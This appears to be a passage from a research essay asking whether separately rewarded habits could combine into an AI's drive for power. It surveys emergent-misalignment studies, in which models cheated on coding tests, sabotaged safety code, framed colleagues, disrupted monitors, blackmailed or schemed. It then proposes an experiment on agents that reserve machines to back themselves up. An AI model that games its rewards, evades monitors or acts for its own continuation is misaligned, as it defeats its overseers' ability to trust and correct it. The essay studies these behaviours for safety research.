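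These experiments mostly trained models to imitate example answers, whereas the piecemeal argument concerns reinforcement learning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested both methods in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. When they rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers in a single field, such as law or car maintenance, it began to give malicious answers in other fields. Because a score contains far less information than an example answer, the team concluded that general misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the network already represents it.

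Wang and colleagues also trained models that cheated on real coding tasks. These models deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often, but did not become broadly misaligned. The results reveal little about a drive for power, because the team didn't count a wish for more power as misaligned unless the answer was malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical. About 11% of the test questions concerned power, including what the model would do as ruler of the world, but a model could have expressed a mild wish for power throughout without affecting the results.

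### A spread that training then confined

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used the company's own training tasks. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks and trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to passing unit tests, and sometimes sabotaged code meant for AI safety research.

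The team then gave the model ordinary safety training in the form of conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This is the model mentioned earlier that cheats when it writes code and behaves well in chat. A narrow reward had given it a broad tendency to misbehave, so habits don't always stay tied to the tasks where they were learned. But the safety training reduced that tendency in conversations and left it in agent work, so a broad tendency can later become limited to some settings.

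Other researchers have found the spread less reliable. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the models learned to cheat, but their wider misbehaviour was uneven. One of the most misaligned, a 7-billion-weight version of OLMo, misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests. Nearly 11 of those 12.8 points came from one test, in which it framed a colleague in 65% of runs. It disrupted a monitor in 4% of runs of another test and gave misaligned answers to Betley's questions 2.5% of the time. A drive to escape control should have raised the rate of disrupting monitors too.

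How a model reasoned while cheating also seemed to affect how much it misbehaved elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues sometimes penalised the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. With the penalty, one model still cheated, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Without the penalty, it reasoned openly about cheating and misbehaved more on other tests. They suspect that cheating without reasoning about it is closer to a memorised trick. If so, an agent that reserves a machine by reflex would be less likely to develop other power-seeking habits than one that first writes that it should always control more than it needs.

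### Why a broad lesson can be easier to learn than a narrow one

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied why a model trained to write insecure code also learns to misbehave more broadly in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025). They trained models on bad medical advice, which normally makes a model misbehave on other subjects too. When they added a penalty for changing its answers on those subjects, the model learned to give bad medical advice and otherwise behaved normally. A model can therefore learn the narrow habit alone, but training doesn't produce that result without added pressure.

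They then compared the two solutions. The general one fitted the training examples better for the same size of change to the network, and its performance fell less when they altered the network slightly.

An invented example shows why efficiency matters. Suppose training can move two settings in a network. One makes all answers worse, and the other makes only medical answers worse. Moving the general setting by one unit changes a medical answer twice as much as moving the narrow one. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights, moves each setting in proportion to its effect, so it moves the general one twice as far. The general setting therefore contributes 2 × 2 = 4 parts of the change in medical answers, and the narrow one contributes 1 × 1 = 1 part. Answers about history, which the narrow setting doesn't affect, still change four fifths as much as medical answers. The general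 setting plays the same role as the shared weight in the toy model of carry-over, but the network had it before training began.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions by varying the training schedule instead. They found no strong run that fitted the examples as well and behaved better elsewhere. They also found that the network's activity on a test question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The other behaviours that come with a learned habit seem to depend heavily on connections the model made earlier.

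All this gives the piecemeal argument a demonstrated mechanism by which narrow training produces a broad tendency, which it had lacked. But the mechanism requires a general disposition that the narrow task can shift. A disposition toward bad conduct fits insecure code and bad medical advice well, while reserving a spare machine is not obviously bad conduct. The efficient general lesson from reserving one might be "gather power", "prepare for trouble" or "spend freely", and only the first would strengthen an interest in allies and in avoiding shutdown.

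### A character the model already knows

Some researchers explain emergent misalignment in terms of the characters a language model can play. The model learns to imitate many kinds of people from human writing, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If training then rewards insecure code, the model becomes more likely to play the sort of character who would write it. As *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the idea, flawed code fits malicious or subversive characters better than a competent assistant. The model then behaves like such a character on other tasks too.

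Wang and colleagues found direct evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They trained a second network to break the model's internal activity into features, then looked for those that had become more active after the harmful training. One, called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Increasing its activity made the original model misbehave, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. Reasoning models that had learned to give bad advice sometimes wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" or another character who was not ChatGPT.

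*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features in four open models to their likely origins. Harmful training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. The team searched a million web documents for text that matched the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

A villain in such a story already combines the three components of power-seeking. Villains hoard wealth, refuse to die and manipulate everyone around them, often for a single purpose. A model that took on the character would get all three together. That would be a shorter route to a general drive than the piecemeal argument describes, and it would require one habit that marks the agent as a bad character rather than three habits rewarded separately. A model that took this route would also be expected to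 pick up traits unrelated to power. The rise in sarcasm fits this, because sarcasm doesn't help an agent acquire machines.

Betley's team ran a control that also favours the character explanation. They trained a model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security class, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. Anthropic's researchers similarly found that telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable could stop the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. In each case the rewarded act stayed the same and only what it implied about the agent changed. If repeated reward for an act were enough to build a broad tendency, that change should have made little difference.

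Reserving spare machines on a software job looks more like the work of a careful engineer than a villain. So the character explanation suggests that most of the habits in the piecemeal argument would be harmless when users and developers allow them, and would spread when the agent has to hide them. An agent that learned to split its machines across several accounts to avoid notice would be much closer to the behavior taught in the harmful experiments.

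The character explanation is incomplete, however. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written text about the right themes wasn't enough to make a model misbehave, and they think the form of the answers, or phrasing typical of a model, plays an important part. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. When asked to play many different people, a version of Qwen3-235B trained on insecure code showed less variety in its internal activity than the original. A model that doesn't keep its characters distinct might misbehave erratically, without the persistence that pursuing power requires.

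Models also lose the bad character easily, at least in some experiments. Wang and colleagues used about 200 examples of good conduct to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. A tendency built up over thousands of rewarded tasks might be harder to remove, but they did not test one.

### Good conduct often stays narrow

Some lessons spread less readily than insecure code does. Training an AI to behave well in a few situations often fails to make it behave well everywhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the fictional dilemmas in which Claude 4 had resorted to blackmail. They trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing the unethical option in very similar dilemmas, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to 3% when the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values. But results on separate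 audits, which covered a wider range of situations, did not improve when training stayed this close to the test.

A very different set of examples, in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, did better. Training on 3 million tokens of them matched the result of 85 million tokens of the dilemmas, and the model also did better on the wider audit. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the reasons for good conduct as well as the conduct itself. But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

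The refusal result contrasts with emergent misalignment, but the two are compatible. A few examples of refusing blackmail fit the character a model already has in most settings, that of a well-behaved assistant, while a few examples of deliberate harm conflict with it. Reserving spare machines is probably closer to the refusals, because it is ordinary behaviour for an agent and so should do little to change the model's general character.

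Kutasov's team also looked for the cause of the blackmail. They considered whether ordinary training had rewarded something like it, or whether skills learned on other tasks had generalised badly, and concluded that neither was the main cause. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model used no tools, so in an agent's role it fell back on what it had learned from human writing about AIs. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its good behaviour were tied to that name. Improvements the team made to the model before reinforcement learning also lasted through it. This is the best evidence so far that a leading company's reinforcement learning did not build up a tendency towards self-preservation in its model, although it covers only one company's mix of tasks and a test made of fictional emails.

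The ideas a model has already learned when it acquires a habit may determine what the habit becomes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models different documents about the values they should have, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models generalised from that training to different values. By the same reasoning, three rewarded habits could combine into a desire for power in one model and into conscientious preparation in another, even if every reward were the same. Ngo's account of how an agent comes to see its separate values as cases of a broader one left open which broader value the agent would choose. The result from Li and colleagues suggests that earlier reading can determine that choice.

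Misbehaviour that looks like one pursuit may be several separate ones. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of Claude 3 Opus, which has schemed to protect animal welfare in some contexts and its own harmlessness in others. It may care about both in every context, or each value may be active only in the contexts where it applies. Mallen and Shlegeris think people are too quick to infer from scheming that an AI has the same long-term goal everywhere.

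### Rewarding the three habits separately

None of these experiments rewarded the three components of power-seeking on separate tasks and then looked for the combination. Researchers could run one by extending the hoarding experiment described earlier. They would start with several copies of one open model and train them on the same mix of coding jobs, trading simulations and negotiations:

| Copy | What training rewards |
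|---|---|
| Neutral | Doing the jobs, with none of the three habits affecting the score |
| One habit (three copies) | Either spare machines, staying in operation or winning allies, on the tasks where that habit belongs |
| Separate habits | All three habits, each on its own tasks |
| Joint habits | All three, on tasks that pay only when the agent uses one to support another |

The test needs to show that the agent acquires one kind of power in order to get another. Counting how often each copy shows all three habits at once would not be enough, because independent habits sometimes occur together.

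The researchers could do such a test in the charity's office. In every run, the agent can reserve a machine that its job doesn't need. In the linked version, the machine could run a backup of the agent if someone switched off the original. In the unlinked version, the machine costs the same but can only store files. The agent knows which it is being offered. If it simply has a habit of hoarding, it should reserve both about equally often, but if its habits have joined, it should more often reserve the one that could run its backup. The researchers could also vary the trustee's role, so that she either approves the bill for machines or has nothing to do with it.

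The copies trained on one habit would help show where any combination came from. If the copy that had only learned to hoard preferred the machine that could run a backup as strongly as the copy with all three habits did, training would not have combined the habits, and a ready-made character or a shared tendency would be the better explanation. If the preference appeared only in the copy that learned the habits separately, the habits would have combined, and the piecemeal argument would have its first direct support. If it appeared only in the copy that learned them jointly, the result would match Yuan and He's finding that a model had to practise combining skills before it could do so.

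Another variation would test the character explanation. Half the copies would train on tasks whose instructions openly permit spare machines, reserves and allies, and half on tasks where the agent earns the same reward by concealing them. If the character explanation is right, emergent misalignment should appear mainly in the copies that learned to conceal. If the habits combined just as readily in the copies that had permission, the reward for the separate habits would explain the combination.

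The preference could be small. Suppose the copy with separate habits reserves the useless machine in 20% of unlinked runs and 30% of linked runs, while the neutral copy does so in 5% of both. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the gap between linked and unlinked runs differs between the copies, the researchers would need about 370 linked and 370 unlinked runs of each copy. They would also have to repeat the training, as in the hoarding experiment, because results can vary between training runs. Golechha trained the same model twice, and it framed a colleague 65% of the time after one training run and 39% after the other.

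Two checks would keep the researchers from misreading the result. First, every copy should also face a job that it can finish only by combining the habits, such as persuading a colleague to approve a second machine so that the work survives a planned outage. If a copy can't combine the habits when a job requires it, the researchers can't learn anything from its failure to combine them when a job doesn't. Second, in some runs, as in the earlier test for a general drive, the agent should know that it will lose everything when the job ends, so that a schemer has no reason to want the backup.
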